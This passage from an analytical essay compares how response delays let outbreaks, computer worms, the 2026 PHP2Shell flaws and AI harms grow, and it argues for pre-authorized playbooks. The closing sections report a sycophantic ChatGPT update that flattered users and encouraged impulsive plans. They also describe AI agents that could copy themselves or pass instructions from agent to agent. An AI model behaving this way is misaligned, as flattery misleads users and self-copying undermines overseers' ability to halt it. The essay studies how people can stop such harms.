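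| | Detected within 7 days | Notified within 1 day | Early response complete within 7 days | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 (41 events) | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand, 2024–2025 (1,435 events) | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The early response had the longest median time in both studies. In the five countries, officials also missed the early response target most often. Thai officials missed the notification target more often than the early response target, but the notification target allows only one day, so a miss may add little delay.

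Responders in the five countries took the first of the seven steps within a day of notification in 80% of events, so the remaining steps took up most of the eight-day median. Apart from the lack of money and staff, the most common obstacles were late laboratory results and shortages of medicines, vaccines and protective equipment. None of the five outbreaks spread by food or water met the response target, and their median was 17 days. Bochner and colleagues noted that the slowest kinds of event often required several ministries, or several departments of one ministry, to work together.

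Money that is ready to spend can save days. After Nigeria set up a fund for investigating outbreaks, the median response time fell from six days to two. In the imagined city, those four days would be one doubling time. National funds may be especially helpful because officials said many of the obstacles were in districts and states, while the help that sped up a response came most often from the national government.

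Preparation for particular diseases may also help. In Thailand, 99% of events involving dangerous communicable diseases met the response target, although only 71% met the detection target. By contrast, none of the events in hotels met all three targets.

Officials in the five countries chose which events to include and assessed their own performance, so the results may overstate how well they did. Bochner and colleagues did not test whether faster responses are associated with less illness and fewer deaths, leaving that to later research.

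### Delays that recur with every patient

The school closure has a single execution delay, whereas contact tracing has one for every patient, because health workers must find the people each patient may have infected before they can quarantine them. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* points out that these contacts can keep infecting others during the search. The recurring delay therefore affects how fast the epidemic grows, and can determine whether it grows at all.

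Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues (2020) modelled this effect in *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19* by simulating chains of infection one day at a time. Before any distancing, each person had an average of four close contacts and nine casual ones a day, and close contacts were four times as likely to catch the virus. Each patient would infect 2.5 others without any measures and 1.2 with physical distancing. They examined whether testing and tracing could bring this number below 1.

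In the model, the testing delay, from a patient's first symptoms to a positive result and isolation, ranged from zero to seven days. The tracing delay, from the result to the quarantine of contacts, ranged from zero to three days. With no delays, testing 80% of patients with symptoms and tracing 80% of their contacts lowered the reproduction number from 1.2 to 0.8. With a testing delay of three days or more, the reproduction number could not fall below 1, even if health workers tested every patient with symptoms and immediately traced every contact.

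The next table shows the share of onward infections prevented per diagnosed patient, with 80% of infected contacts traced.

| Testing delay | Isolation only | With tracing after 3 days | With immediate tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| 1 day | 36% | 47% | 69% |
| 3 days | 14% | 21% | 42% |
| 5 days | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 7 days | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5% |

The effect on the whole epidemic is smaller because many infected people never get tested. The 80% in the top row corresponds to a fall of about 30% in the reproduction number.

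Slow testing reduces the effectiveness of contact tracing more than slow tracing does. Compared with no delay, a three-day wait for a test result lowered effectiveness by 38 percentage points, and a three-day tracing delay lowered it by less than half as much. The patient stays out of isolation until the result arrives, and tracers cannot start without it.

Biology limits what even perfect organization can achieve. In the model, about 40% of infections happen before the infected person has symptoms, so isolating patients on their first day of illness prevents only half of the infections they would cause. Testing contacts immediately would still miss many infections, because PCR, the standard laboratory test, often fails to detect the virus in the first three days after exposure. Kretzschmar and colleagues suggested that the fourth day might be the best time to test. Contacts can quarantine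 before then, but many will turn out not to be infected.

In the model, app-based tracing also reduced transmission much more than conventional tracing, but most of that advantage probably came from faster tests. With 20% of people using an app, app-based tracing cut the reproduction number by 17.6%, compared with 2.5% for conventional tracing. The app scenario assumed immediate tests, while conventional tracing had a four-day testing delay. The app works only if both people have it, so at 20% use it can trace just 4% of contacts.

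The three-day limit is not a general rule. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre agreed that tracing has to be fast, but said the result also depends on the reproduction number before tracing, how soon people seek a test and how well they comply. The systematic review *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions* found that delays of up to three days in the tracing step alone may still be acceptable. It cites one model in which tracing more contacts helped very little once tracing took longer than six days on average, so tracers should start with the contacts who are easiest to find.

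Most of this evidence comes from models. The 18 modelling studies in another review, *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, agreed that prompt and thorough tracing could stop the virus, while slower tracing could only reduce its spread. In the review's 14 observational studies, tracing was also associated with better control, but the review rated this evidence as very uncertain.

### Blocking a worm

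Defenders against a computer worm can block infected machines one by one or block the worm itself everywhere. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated both methods on a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses per second out of about 4.3 billion, so at first it found a vulnerable machine about once every 20 minutes. This gives a doubling time of 14 minutes, compared with 37 for the real Code Red.

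Chance matters early on, because a worm that quickly finds a few victims gets a lasting head start. After four hours without defences, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines in the average simulation, but more than 80% in the worst 5%. Moore and colleagues therefore ran each scenario at least 100 times and judged the defences by how well they contained the worm in all but the worst 5% of runs.

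The first method, address blacklisting, blocks all traffic from each machine known to be infected. It kept infections below 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours only if defenders blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. The second, content filtering, blocks any message that contains the worm's code. It achieved the same result with a reaction time of up to two hours.

The 20-minute limit is the time an infected machine needs to find one victim. If defenders block the machine sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average and the worm dies out, as an epidemic does when the reproduction number is below 1. With blacklisting, as with contact tracing, the delay recurs with every case, so defenders have to meet the limit each time, even if they notice the worm at its first infection. With content filtering, the delay occurs only once, so defenders can let the worm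 double eight or nine times in two hours and still stop it with a single update. This advantage disappears if the worm rewrites its code for each new victim, because every copy would then need its own filter.

Faster worms leave defenders much less time. To keep infections to 10% when a worm made 100 attempts per second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with filtering. At 1,000 attempts per second, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes.

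All these results assume that every network takes part. When Moore and colleagues dropped this assumption, they found that coverage mattered as much as speed. With 75% of customer networks filtering and a two-hour reaction time, the original worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering by just the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through them.

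Even filtering by the 100 largest providers did not contain the worm that made 100 attempts per second. These providers covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines, but the worm infected at least 18% of the machines through the remaining paths, even when filtering began in less than a second. Reacting even faster would not have lowered that share without wider coverage.

These results are for the internet of 2001, and the exact times no longer apply. Moore and colleagues dismissed software updates as too slow to stop a worm, because it took 16 days for most machines to get the update against Code Red, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks. Many phones, browsers and personal computers now update themselves, and home routers shield many devices from random connection attempts. But most web traffic is now encrypted, so an internet provider can rarely search it for a worm's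 code. Content filtering has become easier for companies that decrypt traffic on behalf of websites.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Web servers often still need someone to install an update. In October 2026, a large share of the world's website operators had to install one at short notice because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker without a password run code on a server.

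*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the problem since 2024. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them then. In 2026 the research team Calif built working attacks with the help of AI and reported them to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development. According to *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026), the Foundation acknowledged that a shortage of specialists and decision-making by consensus had slowed work on one flaw for months.

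The plan was to give the fixes privately to the largest web hosts before publishing them. But the flaws' identification numbers leaked, and the project released the fixes a day early, on 21 October. Getting them out to most of the web depended on a handful of people. A developer submitted the final changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer prepared the installable packages.

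The PHP Foundation told everyone running PHP to update immediately (*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). Security agencies advised operators to install the fixes or take their systems offline, according to *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026). Governments across Europe began disconnecting servers, according to PHP Architect.

Many operators were not ready to do either. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that they spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and whether it had installed correctly.

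Attackers were already trying to exploit PHP2Shell before the release. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the release, and widespread attempts began soon after the release, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports a first suspicious request to decoy servers about 16 hours before the release, and attempts from nine addresses in the first 48 hours. The decoys could not be taken over, so its figures count only attempts.

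The attempts seem to have done little damage in the first weeks. Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote in the second week that attackers had exploited decoy servers but that he had seen no evidence of real breaches. Kelly had reported a working exploit online, but Sanabria found that none of the public exploits appeared to work. Whittaker reported that there had been no wave of mass break-ins by 30 October, and attributed this to the early distribution to large hosts and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. These accounts do not support Ferreira's headline, which says that the exploit "ravages servers".

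In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted to PHP2Shell and other flaws found with AI. The mild outcome does not mean that operators were wrong to disconnect servers. On 21 October they could not know how soon somebody would publish a working attack, and for most sites a few hours offline would do less harm than a break-in. According to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of them an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Operators who had updated in October therefore had to update again.

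### One operator or thousands

Operators can block access to their own sites within minutes, but each must separately decide to install the fix and do the work. Whittaker expected installation across the web to continue for some time.

The break-ins that people feared from PHP2Shell would not necessarily have doubled, because an attacker can break into servers without using them to attack others. A worm would have done so. Suppose a worm doubles every day while every machine is vulnerable, and slows down in proportion as operators install a fix. If infected machines stay infected and the worm is far from saturation, the number of doublings after the fix appears is

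doublings = average time to install the fix / doubling time

If every operator installs the fix in one day, the worm doubles once. If 90% take one day and the other 10% take 30 days, the average is 3.9 days and the worm grows 15-fold. The slowest tenth of operators account for most of that growth. If that tenth never installs the fix, the worm keeps growing at a tenth of its original speed until no vulnerable machines are left.

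Gaps in coverage do much less harm in an epidemic than they did in Moore and colleagues' simulation, because patients recover and the simulated machines never did. When each patient infects 1.2 others, preventing slightly more than a sixth of infections is enough to stop the epidemic from growing, so a health ministry can succeed without reaching everyone.

One way to shorten execution is to have a few organizations act for everyone else. In the worm simulation, filtering by 100 large providers worked better than filtering by more than 5,000 customer networks. The PHP Foundation used the same approach when it gave large web hosts the fix early, since one host can update the servers of many customers. But this required months of secrecy, and every additional recipient made a leak more likely. Whittaker thought the attackers whom Amazon saw before the release had either stolen details of the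 flaws or found them independently. A company that runs all the affected machines avoids this problem, and OpenAI has said it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Where no such point exists, operators can still use a quick measure to gain time for a slow one. Moore and colleagues recommended blocking worms first and making repairs afterwards, and the security agencies applied the same reasoning when they advised operators to take unrepaired PHP systems offline. An operator who does not know which machines run PHP cannot take even the first step, and making a list in advance would have saved many operators much of that day.

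## Pre-authorized playbooks: which delays they remove

With a pre-authorized playbook, officials choose the response before anything is spreading, just as website operators could have listed their PHP machines in advance. During the emergency, someone only has to recognize the trigger and give the order.

### The parts of a playbook

A trigger should be easy to observe and hard to argue about. Britain's current rule bans livestock movement nationwide at the start of any outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. In Bangladesh, a United Nations scheme pays for flood relief when the flow of the Jamuna River is forecast to pass a set level at one gauging station, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh*. If the trigger were "a serious flood", officials would first have to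 agree on what counts as serious.

The action has to be just as definite. Before the 2020 floods, the agencies in the Bangladeshi scheme agreed on how much money each would receive, what to spend it on and by when, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*.

Someone must also be able to order the action without asking anyone else, and that person needs a deputy for nights and holidays. In Britain's plan, the government's chief veterinary officer runs the response to an animal disease. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) funds the Bangladeshi scheme. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approves each scheme in advance, and an automated process pays for the approved projects once the trigger occurs (CERF, 2024).

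The order achieves little if nobody can carry it out. According to Anderson's official review, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (2008), the British government had 344 standby contracts for animal disease emergencies at the end of 2007. But the company that incinerated the carcasses that year did not have one. Officials had approached it in February 2006 but never completed a contract.

A playbook also needs an end date for the measure it authorizes, so that restrictions do not continue just because nobody has cancelled them. The playbook itself needs one too, because staff leave, suppliers close and the threat changes. CERF's approvals initially last two years, and the British government revises its animal disease plan annually after a public consultation.

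### What happens to each delay

A playbook moves most of the deliberation to before the event, when delay does no harm. The UN agencies took two months to set up the Bangladeshi scheme. In an outbreak that doubled every week, cases would have grown roughly 400-fold in that time. Some deliberation remains, because someone still has to check that the trigger has occurred.

A pre-authorized playbook cuts the authorization delay to the time one person needs to give an order. It also shortens the execution delay if the money, staff and supplies are ready. It does not remove the detection delay or the lag before a measure takes effect.

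Suppose infections double every three days, and an unprepared government needs two days to detect the outbreak, three to deliberate, one to authorize a response and three to execute it. In those nine days, infections double three times, growing eightfold. If a playbook cuts deliberation and authorization to half a day combined, the total falls to 5.5 days and growth to 2^(5.5/3), or about 3.6-fold.

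Making the decision even faster would reduce growth very little. If the decision took no time, growth would still be 3.2-fold, because detection and execution take five days. Detecting the infection a day sooner or shortening execution by a day would reduce growth to 2.8-fold.

The same playbook helps more when the harm spreads faster. In this example it saves 3.5 days, which reduces the final size by a factor of 2^(3.5/D), where D is the doubling time in days. That factor is 2.2 for a doubling time of three days and 11 for one day. But with one-day doubling, the infection grows 45-fold before the response takes effect, even with the playbook, so the playbook can still fail.

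### Three cases by available time

If the available time is longer than the ordinary response time, ordinary decision-making is enough. If it is shorter than that but longer than the response time with a playbook, only a playbook is enough. If it is shorter than both, no playbook run by people can keep the harm within the limit, and the remaining options are a fully automatic response or measures that slow the harm before anyone notices it.

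The table uses the response times from the example and assumes the harm can grow fourfold before it becomes intolerable, so the available time is two doubling times.

| Case | Available time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision-making suffices | 9 days or more | 4.5 days or more |
| Only a playbook suffices | 5.5 to 9 days | 2.75 to 4.5 days |
| No playbook run by people suffices | Less than 5.5 days | Less than 2.75 days |

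The middle row covers a narrow range of doubling times. The playbook lets this government cope with harms that double about 1.6 times as fast (9 ÷ 5.5). A higher limit would change every doubling time in the table but not this ratio.

The ratio is much larger where deliberation and authorization take up most of the response time. Suppose a company normally takes two days to agree to lock a stolen account, but an analyst with standing permission can do it 15 minutes after the theft. The company can then cope with attacks that move almost 200 times as fast. The analyst would still be too slow for the 27-second attack described earlier.

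A planner should estimate the available time before writing a playbook. If ordinary decisions are fast enough, a playbook may help little and adds a risk of needless action. If even a playbook would be too slow, relying on it could lead people to neglect better protection.

### Foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 and 2007

Britain had two outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease six years apart, and adopted a playbook for the national movement ban in between.

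On 19 February 2001, vets at an abattoir in Essex suspected foot-and-mouth disease in pigs. A laboratory reported a positive test at 13:50 the next day. The agriculture ministry restricted movements near the infected premises on 21 February, but the national movement ban took effect only at 17:00 on 23 February, 75 hours after the test result, according to the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001*.

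Most of this delay was deliberation. According to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), the ministry believed that local restrictions would be enough and that it lacked the evidence for an unprecedented nationwide ban. There was also an execution delay, because the order the minister agreed on the morning of 23 February did not come into force until the late afternoon. Farmers and dealers moved animals on an unprecedented scale that evening. Government epidemiologists later estimated that the virus reached 19 more farms in the seven hours between the signing and the start of the ban.

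In 2002, the government committed in Parliament to imposing a national ban as soon as a laboratory confirmed the first case of any future outbreak (Hansard, 2002). When a laboratory confirmed the first case at a farm in Surrey on 3 August 2007, the government imposed the ban that evening.

| | 2001 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Farms already infected at confirmation | At least 57 | Probably very few |
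| From confirmation to national movement ban | 3 days | A few hours |
| From confirmation to first meeting of the cabinet's crisis committee | 31 days | About 3 hours |
| Local control centre running | After more than a month | Within the first weekend |
| Infected premises in the whole outbreak | More than 2,000 | 8 |

The playbook made the decision faster, but that explains only part of the difference in size. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh University, told a parliamentary committee that a national ban three days earlier would have left the 2001 epidemic at between a third and a half of its actual size, about what one would expect from a doubling time of two to three days. The earlier ban would still have left roughly 700 to 1,000 infected premises. Sumption, Knight-Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Parallels, differences and lessons*, report the same estimate as a reduction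 of a third to a half, which would have left more premises infected.

Much of the rest comes from how far the virus had spread before confirmation. In 2001 it had circulated for weeks among sheep, which often show no symptoms, at a time of year when dealers were moving large numbers of them. About 25,000 sheep passed through one infected market in ten days. In 2007 the virus leaked from a laboratory site near the first farm, probably on 26 July, and infected cattle, whose symptoms are easier to see. The farmer noticed on 29 July that his animals were unwell and called the authorities on 2 August. The area also had few livestock. Since 2001, the government had banned feeding waste food to pigs and required farms to wait several days after receiving animals before moving others out.

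Iain Anderson concluded that early reporting had undoubtedly helped contain the disease and that the quick ban had contributed. He had also led the 2001 inquiry, so he was partly judging how well the government had followed his own advice, but the times in the table do not depend on his judgement.

In 2007, about eight days passed between the probable infection of the first cattle and the ban, and the playbook could shorten only the last few hours. If the farmer had called three days later, much of the advantage over 2001 could have disappeared.

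### Money before a flood

In most disasters, relief agencies must show that people need help before they can raise money to provide it. Bangladesh's flood scheme completes both steps before the flood. Forecasters can detect the danger before any harm occurs, and the flood's peak sets a deadline, although floods do not grow by doubling.

The trigger has two stages, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank that studied the scheme. The first starts preparations ten days before a flood of a size expected once in five years, and the second releases cash to households five days before the flood.

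The Emergency Relief Coordinator approved the scheme only days before its first test, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability*. On 4 July 2020, forecasts of severe flooding later that month met the first trigger. Within four hours, CERF allocated $5.2 million to three UN agencies, its fastest allocation up to then. One of them, the World Food Programme, sent more than 23,000 very poor households enough money for two weeks of food. The agencies and their partners reached about 220,000 people within five days, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. During the previous year's floods, aid had started to arrive after about 100 days.

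An evaluation compared households that received the cash with others that did not. According to a World Food Programme summary, recipients were 17% more likely to move their livestock to safety and 8% less likely to lose small livestock. Since the comparison households got no cash, this result cannot show how much of the benefit came from receiving it early.

To isolate the effect of timing, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, later randomly assigned 300 villages in Bangladesh and 138 in Nepal to receive cash at different times, with the amount held the same within each country. In Bangladesh, the early group received $41 per household starting two days before the flood peaked, and another group received it about a month after the peak. In Nepal, payments of $115 began two days after the peak for the early group and about six weeks after it for the other.

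In the first survey, when only the early group had been paid, that group scored 2.4% higher on food consumption than the other group and reported fewer symptoms of depression and greater satisfaction with life. Once the other group had been paid, the two were about equal, and they remained so in the final survey. The early recipients therefore gained during the worst weeks without being worse off later. Both the payments and the benefits were modest, and there were no lasting differences in income or assets.

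The experiment did not measure the effects of a wrong forecast, because the World Food Programme had chosen the recipients in both groups before the floods. In ordinary use, a scheme that pays before a flood may give money to villages that stay dry and miss villages that flood.

When floods threatened again on 4 July 2024, CERF allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the alert, according to the South Asia Times' *Early Warning*. That saved less than four hours compared with 2020. The aid again took up to five days to reach people, so most of the remaining delay is in delivery.

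### A trigger that paid late

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility also had money and a payout trigger arranged in advance, but the trigger was met too late for the money to help much at the start of a pandemic. The Bank created the facility after the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic to get money quickly to poor countries with outbreaks.

Part of the money came from insurance. Investors bought bonds and insurers signed contracts under which they would lose money if an outbreak met certain conditions, while Australia, Germany, Japan and the Bank's own fund for poor countries supported the facility. For a coronavirus, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the main conditions were

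- at least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- exponential growth in cases, confirmed by an outside company.

Twelve weeks is enough for a harm that doubles weekly to grow 4,096-fold. The requirement for 250 deaths could add to the wait.

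COVID-19 first met the growth condition in the week that began on 31 March 2020. The company needed another week's data to confirm this and three days to write its report, dated 16 April. On 27 April the facility's steering body allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, and all of it had reached them by 30 September. In the 27 days between 31 March and the allocation, an outbreak that doubled weekly would have grown about 14-fold.

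The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) criticized the facility for waiting until an outbreak had already caused many cases and deaths in several countries. The World Bank pointed out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the payout conditions were met. Reported cases probably understated the spread in countries with little testing, but the money could still have arrived before the worst of their epidemics. The payout was also nearly twice the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums.

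The conditions make more sense for insurance than for a playbook. The Bank was buying protection against the worst outbreaks, and investors would have demanded higher premiums for a trigger that paid out more often. Insurers also want proof of a loss, but people trying to stop an outbreak need the money before much loss has occurred. Only affected countries could use the facility, which excluded their unaffected neighbours, and they could not use it to prepare.

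The facility also had a cash fund without these automatic conditions. Its steering body decided on each request, and the money followed within days. It paid $61.4 million towards the response to two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019. A committee that decides case by case can therefore be faster than an automatic payment with a late trigger. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, and closed the facility in April 2021.

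### Choosing how high to set the trigger

A late trigger is avoidable if planners work backwards from the largest tolerable harm, as in the earlier examples of intensive-care beds and reported cases. The trigger must be no higher than

limit / 2^(time from trigger to effect / D)

In the earlier example, the playbook takes effect 3.5 days after detection. With a doubling time of three days, the trigger can be as high as 45% of the limit. Without the playbook, the remaining steps take seven days, so the government must start at 20% of the limit. The playbook therefore allows a trigger more than twice as high, which leaves more time to gather evidence and reduces false alarms.

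A trigger that rarely fires isn't necessarily set too high. The Bangladeshi scheme paid nothing in 2021 or 2022 because no forecast reached its threshold. But if a flood of the required size has a one-in-five chance each year, any two-year period has a 64% chance of passing without one. The trigger is too high if it misses floods that do serious damage, and two years is too short to tell.

False alarms can erode trust even when the trigger meets the act-or-wait threshold described earlier, but planners can reduce the waste by choosing actions that help even if the disaster doesn't happen. For example, if the UN sends very poor families enough money for two weeks of food and the flood does not come, the families still have the money.

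The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry recommended using false alarms of foot-and-mouth disease as practice for teams of vets who could be sent anywhere in the country. This practice keeps a playbook usable, but it benefits the vets more than the farmer whose animals are under restriction.

In 2007, ending the measures too early did more damage to trust. The government declared the outbreak over on 8 September and lifted the remaining movement restrictions. Four days later it confirmed another case and reimposed the national ban. Farmers had been supportive in August, but Anderson found them impatient and ready to challenge the government during the second phase.

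### Events that nobody planned for

Britain had a plan for foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 too. It covered up to ten infected premises at a time, in line with European guidance and the size of most European outbreaks in the 1990s. The virus had reached at least 57 farms before anyone detected it, and the ministry soon ran short of vets. The National Audit Office found that the plan worked in areas with few cases but failed in the worst-hit ones.

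A prepared response can also be designed for the wrong threat. Sumption and colleagues cite the suggestion that British planners expected COVID-19 to behave like influenza, which has vaccines and antiviral drugs. Neither existed for the new virus, so controlling it depended much more on finding and isolating infected people.

Even the Dutch government, which had rewritten its plans after a 1997 swine fever outbreak, missed one way that foot-and-mouth disease could enter the country. It restricted livestock transport on 21 February 2001, one day after Britain confirmed its first case and a month before the Netherlands had its own. The virus still arrived, probably in calves from Ireland that had met infected British sheep at a rest stop in France. The European tracking system did not record such stops.

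Planners can reduce this problem by preparing actions that work against many threats. Britain's 2007 plan covered exotic animal diseases in general, with separate instructions for each. When the first case of bluetongue, a viral disease carried by midges, appeared while foot-and-mouth was still present, the same national control centre dealt with both. A playbook can also cover only the first day or two. Stopping all livestock movements helps wherever the virus came from, and it gives officials time to work out what is unusual about the outbreak.

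Playbooks also need a rule for events that exceed the plan. The 2007 outbreak was too small to test this, but it exposed staffing problems. Planners had expected each local control centre to need about 70 dedicated staff, but the one in Surrey normally had about 250 and at times more than 400. On the first day, only one trained director was available to lead it, and that person had received one day of training and could stay only for the weekend.

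Some gaps were legal. Ministers had prepared powers to close footpaths that ran through infected premises, but farmers and the public wanted closures throughout the surrounding three-kilometre zone. The county council received that power only after a delay. An exercise that went through the first week hour by hour might have exposed the gap, but Anderson found that many exercises since 2001 had been simple discussions around a desk.

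### Alerts that people ignore

A playbook does not help if nobody acts on its trigger. In 2001 the ministry emailed the laboratory to say that samples from the Essex abattoir were on their way. Nobody read the email, so the samples sat there overnight and the vets lost 12 hours of testing time.

A warning can also fail to alarm the people who receive it. Shortly before noon on 3 August 2007, animal health offices received a text message that the samples from Surrey were "not fully characteristic" of foot-and-mouth disease. The local office did not prepare for an outbreak and only began setting up its control centre that evening, after many staff had left for the weekend. The vet at the farm had also hesitated to send samples because she knew how serious a false alarm would be, but a senior duty vet in London insisted.

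No comparable rule existed for COVID-19. British officials rated it a "moderate" threat until 12 March 2020, and Sumption and colleagues suggest that the government may not have set adequate triggers for pandemic measures in advance. An official who doubted the danger could therefore take no action without having to explain why.

A playbook can change what happens when people do nothing. CERF's payment process starts automatically when its trigger occurs, so anyone who disagrees has to step in to stop it. Where a person must give the order, the playbook can require them to record a reason for declining. It can also require the sender of an alert to phone the recipient, then call a deputy if nobody answers within a few minutes. These calls make an alert harder to overlook, but someone must still collect the evidence that triggers it. In 2007, for example, a rule based on confirmed cases would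 have failed if the hesitant vet had never sent the samples.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Officials can easily leave emergency powers in force after the danger has passed, because they are more likely to be blamed for a new outbreak than for the cost of another week of restrictions. That cost can fall on people far from the threat. The 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak was about 500 kilometres from the Scottish border, and many people in Scotland thought the controls disproportionate, according to the Scottish Government's *FMD Review (Scotland) 2007*. The ban on moving livestock came when hill farmers normally bring their sheep down to sell.

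The national ban also needed exceptions, for example to take animals to slaughter or to a vet. Officials wrote many of the licences from scratch during the outbreak, which caused unnecessary hardship. They told Anderson that many licences depended on the details of the outbreak and could not have been prepared in advance, but that they would use the 2007 licences as a starting point next time.

The usual protection is an expiry date, preferably with renewal decided by someone who did not give the original order. But a date alone can end a measure too soon. The British government lifted its restrictions in September 2007, on the first day that European rules allowed, 30 days after cleaning the last known infected farm. Tests on nearby animals had been negative, but at least one infected farm had escaped notice, and Anderson judged the decision wrong. In October, officials instead divided the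 country into zones of high, medium and low risk and relaxed the rules in the safest areas first.

### Graded and reversible first steps

Many of these problems shrink if the first action takes few resources or is easy to undo. The trigger can then be lower, and a false alarm does less damage. Officials are more likely to give the order promptly, and can cancel it if the event turns out to differ from the one they planned for.

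The British plan drawn up after 2001 had an amber alert for a suspected case and a red one for a confirmed case. The UN's scheme for cyclones in Bangladesh also has two stages. Its first trigger releases all the money to the agencies three to five days before a cyclone reaches land, according to OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid. Until forecasts meet a second trigger, the agencies may spend the money only on preparations. If the cyclone turns away, they lose only the cost of preparing.

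Preparing early also saves time. Suppose assembling staff and supplies takes one of the three days of execution in the worked example. If an early alert lets the government do this before the main trigger, the response takes 4.5 days instead of 5.5, and the infection grows 2.8-fold instead of 3.6-fold.

The same approach can prepare an irreversible action without committing anyone to it. In August 2007, the government had 50 vaccination teams and about 300,000 doses ready within a week of the first confirmed case. Ministers then followed a decision tree prepared in advance and chose not to vaccinate. The government had paid for the preparation, but farmers were not left with vaccinated animals that might have been hard to sell.

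A mild first step may be too weak against a harm that doubles quickly, so it is better to start with a strong measure and limit how long it lasts. On the evening of 3 August 2007, Northern Ireland stopped animals arriving from Great Britain and banned movements within its own borders. More than 40 vets traced every animal imported since 1 July and found no signs of foot-and-mouth disease. The authorities lifted the internal ban at 12:45 on 5 August, less than two days after imposing it.

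## How fast AI harms can double

Whether people can stop a harm from AI in time, with or without a playbook, depends on how fast the harm doubles. But warnings that AI acts at "machine speed" are often about something that does not double.

### Four meanings of machine speed

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, could delete a company's customer records in a single two-second action. Nobody could intervene in time, but the loss would not grow afterwards. The decisions that matter come beforehand, such as whether to keep backups and whether to let the agent delete anything.

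A criminal can also run many agents in parallel. If a thousand agents each break into one website a day, the total rises by a thousand every day. The criminal can pay for more agents, but the break-ins do not produce new ones. A worm that starts on one machine and doubles its infections daily would trail these agents for 13 days and overtake them on the 14th.

Only self-sustaining spread has a doubling time. In this kind of spread, each infected machine infects others, or each copy of an agent makes further copies.

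A company that updates a popular chatbot can expose hundreds of millions of people to the same fault almost at once. The harm then starts near its maximum rate instead of growing towards it.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* includes broader meanings of speed, such as new technologies arriving faster than earlier ones did. It compares the danger to a car's stopping distance, because even perfect brakes do not help a driver who has no time to react. These meanings concern the general pace of change rather than the spread of a particular harm.

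### A faulty update to ChatGPT

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, could encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours. The full response took about four days from the end of the release.

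The doubling model does not apply here because the number of sycophantic replies each day depended on how many people used ChatGPT, not on how many such replies they had already received. Responding in two days would have roughly halved the harm, and taking eight days would have doubled it. If the harm had doubled daily, responding in two days would have cut it by three-quarters, and taking eight would have multiplied it by 16.

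The best protection against exposing every user at once is to release an update in stages. If OpenAI had first given the new version to 1% of users, the same four-day response would have exposed about 5 million people instead of 500 million. But a small trial does not reveal every fault. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later said it would treat such concerns as reasons to block a release.

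### Software that spreads itself

Harm from AI could sustain itself through self-spreading software, instructions that pass from agent to agent, or agents that obtain computing power to run more copies of themselves. Self-spreading software is the best understood of these, because people have written it for decades without AI.

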